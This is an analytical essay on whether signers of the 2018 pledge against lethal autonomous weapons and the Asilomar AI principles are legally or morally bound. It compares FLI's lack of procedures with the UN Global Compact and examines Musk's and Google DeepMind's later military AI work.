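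Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC can enforce a "voluntary" commitment if a company makes it publicly and then fails to keep it. The law firm was writing about the commitments that seven AI companies, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced at the White House in July 2023. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It had also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own rules. Vague wording is only a partial defence, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer.

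This argument fits some organisations that signed the 2018 pledge fairly well. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute (2018) presented the signing as "concrete action" and named some of the companies involved. If a robotics company advertised its signature in its sales brochure while secretly selling autonomous weapons, a customer who had chosen it for its ethics could reasonably feel deceived. Lucid's stricter statement about weaponry of any kind would be even easier to enforce, because it is clearer than the pledge.

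The FTC's authority is much harder to apply to an individual's signature. A professor who signs is not usually selling anything, and a consumer is unlikely to buy a product because one of its engineers once signed a pledge. A founder who uses a personal signature to promote the company is an intermediate case. The FTC's authority generally does not extend to nonprofits, which excludes most universities.

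The comparison with Safe Harbor also has a weakness. Many of those cases involved companies whose certification had lapsed, which is easy to check. If a company advertised that it complied with the Asilomar principles, the claim would be hard to prove false, because most of the principles do not say who should do what. The FTC could more easily disprove a company's claim to stay out of autonomous weapons, at least where the weapon was plainly autonomous.

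Deception law also covers what a company says more than what it builds, so a company can generally keep working on the weapon if it drops the claim and tells its customers. The FTC also has to choose to bring a case. Kelley Drye thought in 2023 that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the White House commitments. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration recommended reviewing FTC investigations and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, so a case based on a voluntary pledge now looks less likely. Kelley Drye notes that state authorities have similar powers, so they could bring one too.

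Investors would have to meet a stricter test. To win a securities fraud case, they generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, that they relied on it when they traded, and that it caused their loss. In *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), shareholders sued after Mark Hurd, the chief executive, publicly praised the company's ethical standards and then violated its code of ethics. Hurd had resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation into his relationship with a contractor and his expense reports, and the share price fell. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the shareholders because it regarded the code as aspirational, describing how people at the company ought to behave rather than guaranteeing that they all did. Otherwise, almost any misconduct at a company with a published code could become securities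 fraud.

The Asilomar principles are aspirational in this sense. The pledge's "we will neither participate in nor support" is more definite, so a court might not dismiss it as an aspiration. But it is a statement about the future, so it would be false when made only if the signer did not mean it. A listed company would run a greater risk by telling investors that it had no autonomous weapons projects when it did. That claim is about the present and could be fraudulent whether or not the company had signed anything.

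### When a public declaration binds a state

States can bind themselves by public declarations in a way that private signers cannot. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, over French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and two of his ministers said at press conferences, in a UN speech and elsewhere that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the court held by nine votes to six that these statements had bound France, so it saw no need to decide the original dispute.

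In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public declarations that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, even though it had received nothing in return and Australia had not accepted the declarations as enough. The court reasoned that a state binds itself when it makes a declaration publicly and intends to be bound, and that other states may then rely on it in good faith. It added that courts should read such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. When France announced more underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

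Under international law, a public and definite declaration can bind a state without anyone's acceptance, if the person making it has authority to speak for the state and intends it to be legally binding. This rule doesn't cover the private signers of the 2018 pledge. If it did, the pledge would look more binding, because it was public, its central commitment was definite, and it needed no acceptance. But the invitation to "express your support" would still make an intention to be legally bound hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute also lists 30 countries under the pledge that had endorsed the call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, "independent from this pledge". These countries did not bind themselves either, since they only backed a ban.

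The Asilomar principles are best described as soft law, meaning written standards that guide conduct but no court enforces. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant counted 634 soft law programmes for AI in *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The pledge is soft law too, though its signers set the standard only for themselves. Soft law can become binding if someone copies it into a binding document. A company could, for instance, write the pledge's wording into its licences and then sue a customer who used its software in an autonomous weapon, but the signers did not promise to do this.

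### To whom did the signers make their promise?

Most promises between friends are morally binding although no court would enforce them, so a signatory with no legal duty may still have a moral one. On a common view, a promise gives somebody a claim. If Anna promises Ben a lift to the airport, Ben can complain if she does not turn up, but he can also release her by saying he will take the train. H. L. A. Hart, in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), used promises as a standard example of a right that one person holds against another and can waive.

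The Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons has no obvious promisee, someone to whom the promise was made and who could release the signers from it. The signers address governments just before they make the promise, but it would be strange if a defence ministry could release engineers from a promise not to build its weapons. It would be almost as strange if the institute, a non-profit that collected the signatures, could quietly cancel a public promise. The people whom these weapons might kill have the most at stake, but they could not meet to release anyone.

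If the promise was to the public, it is harder to escape than an ordinary promise, because a signer who has second thoughts has nobody to ask for release. The promise binds them until there is a good enough reason to break it.

The signers may instead have made something closer to a vow, a commitment owed to no one else. Their phrase "we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard" sounds like one. A person who vows to give up meat and starts eating it again has perhaps let themselves down, but they have not wronged the friends who heard the vow. Likewise, a signer could abandon a vow after serious thought, though other people might reasonably trust their next one less. This reading does not fit the rest of the text very well, because the signers published their commitment in order to influence governments and companies, and people who do that normally want others to count on them.

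### Expectations and assurance

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains promises by the assurance they give. Roughly, if Anna deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something, knowing that he wants to be sure of it, and both understand that she is doing so, she must do it unless he releases her or she has a special justification. This obligation holds even if Ben has lost nothing, because he wanted to be able to count on Anna and she told him that he could.

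Scanlon treats a mere statement of intention differently. Someone who leads others to expect something, without assuring them of it, must take reasonable care that they don't suffer a significant loss if the plan changes, and a timely warning is often enough. Stefano Ermon's remark that he did not want his work to help develop weapons probably counts as such a statement. If he later changed his mind, he might owe some people a warning, but he would not be breaking a promise. A warning is not enough for the 2018 pledge, because its signers went further and said what they would not do.

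On this account, the obligation also depends on who knew about the signature. Newspapers around the world reported DeepMind's signature, and employees, customers and governments could all form expectations based on it. Perhaps nobody has ever read the name of a graduate student 3,000 places down the list, in which case it is hard to see whom that student assured of anything. It seems odd that two people could make the same promise and only the famous one be bound by it. A defender of Scanlon could reply that the student offered assurance to anyone who might look, including her colleagues, but his account requires more than an offer of assurance.

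Promises that nobody believes raise a related problem. Scanlon discusses a friend who never repays his debts and begs for one more loan, promising to pay it back. The lender doesn't believe him but gives him the money anyway. Most people would say that the friend still has to repay it, even though he has created no expectation that he will. An account based on expectations would also imply that a company has less of an obligation under the pledge if the public already assumed it was lying. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace further object in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003) that a promise usually gives assurance *because* people think it binds the promiser, so the assurance cannot fully explain why it binds. These objections make it unwise to rest the whole moral case on expectations, but they do little to excuse a prominent signer whom many people believed.

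### A commitment among the signers

In Margaret Gilbert's account, the signers are answerable to one another. She argues in *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006) that people can form a joint commitment by openly showing one another that they are ready to do something together. Two people walking together have such a commitment, so if one turns back without a word, the other is entitled to object, even if neither made an explicit promise. Unless they have some other understanding, neither can end the commitment alone.

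The pledge has some features of a joint commitment. The signers wrote as "we, the undersigned", and FLI published their names. If they formed such a commitment, a signer who changed their mind would owe the others an explanation and need their agreement to leave. Getting agreement from thousands of strangers is impossible in practice, and the pledge has no procedure for leaving.

The more natural reading of "we" is "each of us". Anyone could add a name without the existing signers' consent, and one person's departure would not make the others' promises pointless. An AI researcher can keep the promise alone, unlike a promise to go for a walk together. On this reading, the other signers may be disappointed in someone who leaves, but they have no more authority than anyone else to release that person from the promise.

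Gilbert's account suits the Asilomar conference better than it suits the pledge. In *Modelling Collective Belief* (1987), she describes a poetry group that settles on an interpretation of a poem. The others may then criticize a member who flatly contradicts it without saying that they are giving a personal opinion. The participants at Asilomar settled their text in much the same way, so one who later dismissed a principle in public could expect complaints from the others. This duty covers only what people say, so it would not keep anyone from working on a particular system. It is also easy to satisfy. Dan Weld openly expressed misgivings about one principle without violating the duty, because he was speaking for himself.

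### Does a change of circumstances excuse a signer?

If the pledge counts as a promise, a signer who simply comes to find weapons work more interesting has no excuse for breaking it, because promises are largely meant to rule out that kind of reconsideration. Changed circumstances are a harder case. Henry Sidgwick noted in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people disagree about whether a promise still binds when circumstances have changed materially since it was made. International lawyers make some allowance for such changes, even for states. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2006 that a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, but that a fundamental change of circumstances can count in the state's favour.

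Changed circumstances are a weak excuse for breaking a pledge if the signers could have foreseen them and promised anyway. The most likely excuse for working on autonomous weapons is that rival countries are building them. But in 2018 the signers warned that one group acting alone "could too easily spark an arms race", and they gave that danger as a reason for the pledge. Rivals' weapons are therefore a weak reason for dropping the promise, because the signers made it knowing that others might build them.

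An engineer whose country is under attack has a stronger case for breaking the pledge. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), argued that a more urgent duty can outweigh a promise without cancelling it. Someone who breaks an appointment to help accident victims acts rightly, but still owes something to the person left waiting. By the same reasoning, the engineer might be right to work on an autonomous weapon during the invasion, but she should say openly that she is departing from the pledge and return to it when the emergency ends.

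New evidence about the weapons could also matter. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill far fewer civilians than human soldiers do, that would weaken the signers' practical argument that such weapons would be destabilising and could become instruments of violence and oppression. But the signers also had a moral objection to letting machines take lives when other people, or nobody at all, would be culpable, and that objection would still apply if fewer civilians died.

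## Who checked compliance, and how could a signer withdraw?

FLI checked whether the people on its lists were real and had signed. It had no procedure for checking what they did afterwards, and none of the five texts explains how to withdraw.

### How FLI checked signatures

The Future of Life Institute explains beside its lists of signers that it confirms each signer's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entry. It calls a signature "verified" if it has also contacted the person directly or found a public declaration in which they say they signed.

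These checks cover only signatures. Monitoring compliance would require checking whether a signer's later conduct fits the text, and FLI's explanation does not mention conduct. The word "verified" on a list of people who have renounced autonomous weapons could therefore mislead readers, who might assume that somebody has looked into the signers' work.

Some errors got past the filters. About a dozen names appear twice on the pledge's list, including the companies Neuron Soundware and Rushboard Technologies and the robotics researcher Marco Dorigo. One organisation is listed as "founder" and another as "Journal", perhaps because people typed in the wrong box. These errors are too few to change the total of 5,218 much.

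FLI had more trouble with signatures in 2023, on its open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that the rapper's name seemed to have appeared at the top of the list, and that several people working in AI did not trust the other names either. FLI stopped displaying new signatures for a while so its staff could catch up.

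### Correcting or removing a name

In the "Signature corrections" section of the Asilomar page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives an email address for people who think it added their name by mistake or who have other concerns about how their name appears. A signer who had changed their mind could write to that address, but the section doesn't mention changes of mind. On the pledge page, FLI only invites readers to contact it with questions.

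The published texts contain no duty to report, no body to hear complaints, no expiry date, no exit procedure and no penalties. These omissions matter most for the 2018 pledge, because its signers made a promise that they could break. The lack of checks on signers is also a little odd in the Asilomar principles, because their signers wanted checks on AI systems. They wanted the systems to be safe "verifiably so where applicable and feasible" and wanted a competent human authority to be able to audit any AI system's part in a court decision.

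FLI would probably delete a signer's name on request. But its pages don't list withdrawn names, so an outsider could find out whether anyone has left only by comparing old copies of the lists. Deleting a name without notice would also be a poor way to leave the pledge, because it would hide the signer's promise without releasing them from it.

Joining is much easier than withdrawing, since the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* still invites readers to sign the pledge and the Asilomar principles. A researcher who signed the pledge in 2018 and lost faith in it in 2020 still counts towards the total unless she asks FLI to remove her, so nobody can tell from her silence whether she still supports it. The same applies to signers whose companies have since taken military contracts.

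FLI has also used old signatures for new purposes. Its index includes a statement read at the UN talks in August 2018 "on behalf of" the signatories of its open letter on autonomous weapons. The signatories had no formal way to approve the statement or object to it.

The entries are out of date. On the Future of Life Institute's list, Musk is still chief executive of "Tesla Motors", although the company dropped "Motors" from its name the year before the pledge. Peter Eckersley, who died in 2022, is still listed as chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation. This is harmless in a historical record of who signed, but misleading when someone cites the current total as the number of people who support the pledge today.

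Defunct and renamed companies are a bigger problem, because it is unclear who has to keep their promises. Element AI, a Montreal company, signed the pledge and then sold itself to the software company ServiceNow. Snips, a signatory that made voice assistants, sold itself to Sonos. The list still includes Element AI and Snips but not their buyers, so the engineers who moved to ServiceNow joined a company that had not signed the pledge.

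A signer can also grow through a merger. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, the name already listed first among the pledge's organisations. The pledge has no rule on whether DeepMind's promise now covers the researchers who came from Google Brain. An annual request for confirmation would have forced the company to answer that question.

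### How the UN Global Compact handles members

The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme launched in 2000, has procedures for almost everything that FLI left open. Its members commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, which are broad, like the Asilomar principles. According to Global Compact Network Kenya, the scheme includes more than 20,000 companies in over 160 countries.

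| | FLI's statements, 2015 to 2018 | UN Global Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Web form | Letter of commitment from the chief executive; companies also pay an annual fee |
| Reporting | None | Every year for companies, every two years for other members |
| Checks on conduct | None | None |
| Complaints | None | An office handles credible allegations of serious abuse |
| Sanction | None | Public "non-communicating" label, then removal |
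| Expiry | None | Membership ends if the reports stop |
| Withdrawal | No procedure | On request, with the reason on public record |
| Subsidiaries | No rule | A parent company's report also counts for its subsidiaries |

The UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025) required a company to file its report between 1 April and 31 July. The report included a statement of continued support from a top executive, together with a questionnaire or a sustainability report. The public website listed a company that missed the deadline as "non-communicating". If the company still had not reported by 31 December, the Compact removed it the next day and published its name.

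Suppose the 2018 pledge had worked this way, and a robotics company that signed it began selling an autonomous gun turret in 2022. By the following summer, its chief executive would have had to admit the sale, sign a false statement, or say nothing and lose the company's place on the list. The procedure would not have exposed a false statement, but critics would have had a recent statement to challenge or could have learned something from the company's silence.

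The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* sets out a more cautious procedure for complaints. The office first filters out frivolous allegations, then asks the company to reply in writing. A company that refuses for two months to discuss the matter may become "non-communicating". The office removes a company for abuse only as a last resort, normally after the company has admitted the abuse or a court has found it guilty, but it can also remove a company whose presence damages the Compact's reputation. Everyone involved is supposed to keep the matter confidential until the case is over. A removed company that corrects the problem can apply to return.

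The UN Global Compact keeps a record when a participant withdraws. Its *Company Information* entry for the Global Impact Coalition, a Swiss business association that joined in April 2025, lists its status as "Delisted" and the reason as "Participant requested withdrawal". FLI could have added a line like this to its lists with almost no effort.

The Compact adopted its reporting rules in 2004 but did not remove anyone under them until January 2008, when it removed 394 companies, according to CSRwire. The UN Global Compact (2015) announced that it had expelled 657 companies during 2014. By 2025 the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 19,165 former members, nearly as many as the companies then taking part.

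Most of this enforcement concerned paperwork. The Compact acknowledges in its policy that it has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor how members perform, and nobody at the Compact verifies the reports. A company that pollutes heavily can remain a member if it files its reports on time. The Compact is no better than the pledge at checking conduct, and neither is unusual. *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (Thrall, 2021) cites a count of schemes run jointly by public bodies and companies in which only 13% had any capacity to monitor members and only 8% had any capacity to enforce their rules.

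### Do reporting rules change what companies do?

Reporting without verification seems to change what companies publish more than how they behave. The most critical study, *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014), followed nearly 3,000 US companies from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which belonged to the Compact. A ratings agency had scored all the companies on "strengths", such as having a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and on "concerns", such as heavy emissions or labour abuses in the supply chain. Fixing a concern usually costs a company much more than adding a strength.

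Berliner and Prakash compared how members' ratings changed after joining with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years. Members' strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations more than non-members', a large improvement, but their concerns also rose by about 0.7 standard deviations more. The researchers conclude that members benefited from the UN's reputation, took some easy steps and avoided the more demanding ones.

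That conclusion may be too harsh. Companies that join a UN scheme may attract more attention from journalists and campaigners, who then uncover existing problems. The results also depend on the method. When the researchers counted individual strengths and concerns instead of using standardised scores, still comparing each company with its own past, the increase in concerns was only marginally significant and the increase in strengths was not significant, which is not surprising with 42 members. The study gives no sign that joining reduced the serious problems, though it does not prove that joining made companies worse.

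*Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* covers companies around the world from 2007 to 2015 and measures harmful incidents rather than ratings. Privately owned companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact, but companies listed on a stock exchange did not. The researchers think the best explanation is a conflict between shareholders, who would pay for reform, and the people who would benefit from it. The two results are compatible because Berliner and Prakash studied only listed companies.

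Thrall found a more modest benefit. He studied how the world's largest multinationals responded when a human rights organisation asked them to answer allegations. Members of the Compact were 14.6 percentage points more likely than non-members to reply publicly, give or take roughly 9 points. A company can reply without changing its conduct, but the reply gives critics a statement they can check and quote later. The pledge's signers have no comparable duty to answer anyone.

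Public labels can also hurt a company's share price. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, an event study of companies that failed to report, found that their share prices fell by 1.6% more than expected over five trading days. This gives large listed companies a reason to file, though not necessarily to behave better. The threat is weaker for unlisted companies. Rasche, Gwozdz and colleagues (2022), in *Which firms leave multi‐stakeholder initiatives?*, found that small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave the Compact than large or listed ones. Many of the companies that signed the pledge are small.

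Independent inspection has a better record than self-reporting. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, at first relied on its members' good faith, and several studies found that it did little to reduce pollution. Berliner and Prakash cite an early study in which members began to pollute less than non-members after the programme introduced outside monitoring in 2005. They also cite mixed results for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, which improved legal compliance in the United States but apparently not in Britain. Audits seem to help in some places, but they need something definite to inspect, such as the smoke from a chimney, and it is harder to say what an auditor of the Asilomar principles would measure.

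### Attempts to check from outside

FLI did not monitor companies, so campaigners tried to. The best-known attempt is *Don't be evil?*, a 2019 survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* describes the survey as one of four PAX reports in a series on who might be involved in developing autonomous weapons.

PAX asked 50 companies from 12 countries about their activities and policies. The companies worked in areas such as AI software, pattern recognition, drones and ground robots. PAX graded them on whether they were developing relevant technology, worked on relevant military projects and had committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* rated seven companies as "best practice", 22 as "medium concern" and 21 as "high concern", meaning that they did relevant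 work, had military projects and had made no such commitment.

PAX considered Amazon and Microsoft among the riskiest companies. Anduril, Palantir, Clarifai and the Canadian company AerialX did not answer its repeated requests to explain their positions. Google was one of the seven companies with the best grade, because its 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons. It also told PAX that it had carried out more than 100 internal reviews of projects and deals, but PAX had no access to them. Google dropped the passage on weapons from its principles in February 2025, so its 2019 grade is no longer a good guide to its policy.

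The survey was useful because it got public answers from companies that might otherwise have said nothing, and because it counted a refusal to answer against them. But the best grade required a clear commitment, and PAX could not easily tell whether a company was keeping one, so a dishonest company with a well-written policy could have received a better grade than an honest company with no policy.

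PAX was also not auditing the 2018 pledge. It picked companies for their technology, whether or not they had signed, and none of those named in its summary is on the pledge's list of organisations. It did not go through the signers one by one, as outside researchers later did with the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments. FLI evidently thought PAX's kind of scrutiny worthwhile, since Gronlund (2019), in *New Report*, publicised the survey on FLI's website.

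In its answer to PAX, VisionLabs said that its contracts prohibited military use of its technology and that it monitored what its partners built with it. A company that does both has a fair chance of finding out whether a customer has put its software in a weapon. The pledge did not commit its signers to either measure, though a stricter one could.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ways for developers to prove what they say about themselves. Bengio, who had signed the pledge, was a co-author. They argued that principles were not binding, that it was often unclear how to act on them, and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer was following them. They pointed out that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep planes safe, not because of its publicity about safety.

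The report proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence. Its ten recommendations include institutional measures, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety problems, and a shared record of AI incidents. Others concern software and hardware, including logs that help investigators trace the cause of an accident and precise measurements of the computing power a project uses.

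The pledge is hard to verify as it stands. A company could make it checkable by stating each January that it has no contract to supply software for selecting human targets, and by letting an auditor read its contracts. The auditor could then catch a false statement, provided no contract was secret. Military contracts often are, so a weapons pledge is one of the harder kinds to verify. Brundage and colleagues warned that not every important claim can be verified, and that governments would still need to give developers the right incentives.

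### The case for having no procedures

FLI's approach is reasonable because people sign short, undemanding texts more readily, and a campaign that wants to show how many researchers share a worry needs as many signatures as possible. The Center for AI Safety said it kept its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) succinct because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It also wanted experts to see how many others shared those concerns. A reporting duty would not help with either aim.

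The Compact's experience suggests that a pledge with such a duty can lose many signatories. When the Compact began enforcing its reporting rule for charities, universities and other non-business members in late 2016, it lost more than 2,300 of them within about a month, over two-fifths of the total, according to Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*. They were removed for failing to file a form, and most had probably not turned against human rights.

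Georg Kell, who ran the Compact for many years, also defended its low entry barrier. He said in 2010 that it allowed organisations with serious problems to join the conversation and improve. A company with poor labour conditions can sensibly join a scheme to learn, but this argument works less well for the pledge, because a company that is building autonomous weapons cannot sign a promise to stay out of them and improve gradually.

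The strongest part of the defence is that FLI had no right to enter a laboratory, read a contract or question an employee. It had also been a volunteer organisation as recently as 2015. Asking most of the individual signers every year whether they had built weapons would have been pointless, because they had nothing to report. They include a barista, a primary school teacher and a school bus driver.

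This explains why FLI did not monitor conduct, but not why it didn't use simpler procedures. Only about 260 of the pledge's signers are organisations. FLI could have emailed each of them once a year to ask whether it still stood by the pledge, and printed the date of its latest reply beside its name. This would not have required inspectors or access to secret work. Some organisations would have ignored the email, and the list would have looked less impressive, but readers could have seen which endorsements were current and which dated from 2018.

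## What happened when signers later worked on military AI?

Elon Musk and Google DeepMind both signed the 2018 pledge, and critics have since faulted both for their involvement in military AI deals or contests. Musk has the weaker defence, because his companies entered a weapons contest whose later stages include attacking targets. DeepMind's defence depends on how responsible a seller is for what a buyer does. Neither has suffered much as a result, and other people have cited the pledge against them more often than they have mentioned it themselves.

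Four questions help to test how far a signature bound the signer in each case: in what capacity they signed, whether the text covers their later conduct, whether they explained themselves or withdrew, and what they lost as a result.

### Elon Musk and the drone swarms

Musk signed the 2015 weapons letter and the 2018 pledge as an individual, and the 2017 letter as a company founder. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (February 2026) reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, Musk's AI company, had entered a secretive contest to produce voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and Reuters could not confirm the story at first, according to domain-b's *SpaceX reportedly joins Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarming technology*.

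Two Pentagon bodies launched the $100 million contest in January. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, from writing software to testing it in the real world. The software has to turn a spoken order into digital instructions and coordinate many drones in the air and at sea. Later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them. SpaceX was already a defence contractor, but it had worked on rockets and satellites rather than weapons software.

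Neither of the letters contains a promise, so the case against Musk rests on the 2018 pledge.

**The argument that Musk broke the pledge.** The promise covers development, so it applies before anyone sells or fires a weapon. Suppose a commander tells a swarm of thirty drones to destroy the vehicles on a ridge, and the drones divide the vehicles among themselves and attack. A person started the attack, but software chose each drone's target. The Pentagon contest seems to be heading towards something like this, since its later stages include "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, quoted the pledge's promise and accused Musk of giving up his principles for government money.

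**The argument that he did not.** The commander could instead tell one drone to hit one particular truck, and few people would call that an autonomous weapon. Voice control on its own is just a new way to operate a drone. The Decoder reported that several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands, so that it would not control how the drones behave. Anthropic also applied, unsuccessfully, although its chief executive has reservations about building language models into fully autonomous weapons. The company judged that its proposal did not cross its own red lines, so a company could enter the contest without thinking it had agreed to build a weapon that chooses its own targets.

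Musk's own promise covers what he has SpaceX and xAI do, even though neither company signed. Nobody has reported who decided to enter the contest, but the two companies are unlikely to have joined one this large against his wishes.

The question of human control is harder to settle because it depends on whether a person has to approve each target, which the available descriptions of the contest do not specify. The best evidence against Musk is how much of the work his companies took on. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project. OpenAI, which took part through a partner called Applied Intuition, limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and ruled out using its technology to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets. OpenAI had not signed the pledge, but its limits were closer to the pledge than those of the companies run by Musk,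 who had signed it.

Musk could therefore have taken part with much less risk of breaking his promise. Working on every stage, including the attack, probably breaks the pledge unless the finished system requires a person to approve each target, and there is no public evidence that it does.

The contest's outcome does not settle the matter either. The contest should have ended around July 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a winner. In April, xAI, OpenAI and Palantir were among the companies still named as selected competitors. Outsiders cannot tell whether Musk's companies produced a working system.

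### Musk at the Pentagon

Musk then took on a more personal role as a director of Project Meridian, a study of the technology that US forces will need in future wars. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced the study on 30 September 2026. Musk's co-directors are Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the defence company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. In *Project Meridian*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Hegseth's memo lists AI and autonomy among the fields that will change how wars are fought. The directors must identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them.

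Musk is doing this work himself, so this time it does not matter that his companies never signed. But advising on future weapons does not necessarily break the pledge. The study could recommend better defences against drones, or a requirement that a person approve every strike. If Musk recommends that the US build weapons that select and attack people without human intervention, he will have supported their development in almost any sense of the word. The directors' findings are due by 28 January 2027, as a public report with a classified annex, so some relevant recommendations may never become public.

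Hegseth said the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies", and that its purpose was to identify the domains and capabilities the US must master. That makes it less likely that a signer would have joined in order to argue for limits, which could be a good reason to join because a co-director would be well placed to do so.

SpaceX and xAI did not immediately comment on the drone contest, and neither The Decoder nor Tangermann quotes Musk explaining how it fits with what he signed. He has not visibly withdrawn, since his name is still on the Future of Life Institute's list. The change has brought him some bad press. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, reported concerns that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. That conflict of interest would exist even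 if Musk had never signed anything.

Seven months after the first reports on the contest, Hegseth gave him a leading role in planning future weapons, so his signature had not made the Pentagon distrust him.

### Google's change of principles

Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis signed the pledge. Google did not sign it, but in 2018 it published its own AI principles. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that the company would not design or deploy AI for weapons intended to hurt people, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

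On 4 February 2025, Google removed both undertakings. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, published a post about the updated principles. They wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments with shared values should create AI that "supports national security". They also referred to global competition and a more complex geopolitical landscape. According to AFP, the post did not mention the promises Google had dropped.

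Three days later, a newspaper published Olson's column *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*. She was troubled that Hassabis in particular had put his name to the justification, because he had signed the pledge in 2018. In her view, that promise "hasn't counted for much".

Olson is right that Hassabis's public position had changed, but deleting the principle did not break the pledge. The principle covered all of Google and every kind of weapon designed to hurt people, including a missile that a person aims, while the pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Google could drop its broader promise without developing any weapon, and it could not cancel what DeepMind and Hassabis had promised separately. If anything, the deletion made the pledge more important, because DeepMind could no longer rely on Google's rule to keep it out of weapons work.

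### The classified agreement of 2026

Google's military work grew quickly after that. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot service based on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the department's unclassified networks. On 27 April, Google agreed to extend access to classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

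The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings, and Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions. Google also cannot see what military users ask the models or what they do with the answers, because classified networks are cut off from the internet.

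This is close to the hypothetical sale that the pledge's wording doesn't settle, in which a company supplies a general-purpose model and an army builds the weapon itself. Google's spokesperson drew a similar distinction, telling Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to existing models did not amount to developing special models for it.

A stronger objection concerns the wording on human control. The pledge's signers agreed that the decision to kill should "never be delegated to a machine". The contract allows autonomous weapons if oversight is "appropriate", a word it does not define. The Pentagon could consider it appropriate for an officer to approve an area and a time period and let a drone choose whom to attack there. Under the pledge, that would still be a machine selecting and engaging targets. The Next Web also considers the wording advisory rather than a real prohibition.

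The agreement mentions autonomous weapons by name, so Google cannot plausibly claim that it never thought about them. DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is in a similar position. Both could know that such a use is possible without knowing that a particular project intends it. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini to build a lethal autonomous weapon, so the agreement does not establish a breach of the pledge. But it makes the pledge very hard to keep with confidence, because DeepMind might supply part of such a weapon and never find out. A signer who took the pledge seriously would have wanted a firmer prohibition or a way to check.

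Google acted more in line with a cautious reading of the pledge when it left the drone contest. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (Bloomberg, 2026) revealed in April that the company had told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review and disappointed several employees who had worked on the entry. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it wanted to focus on work for which its models were most effective. Google did not mention the pledge in either explanation. The ethics reviewers may have considered it, but nobody has reported that they did.

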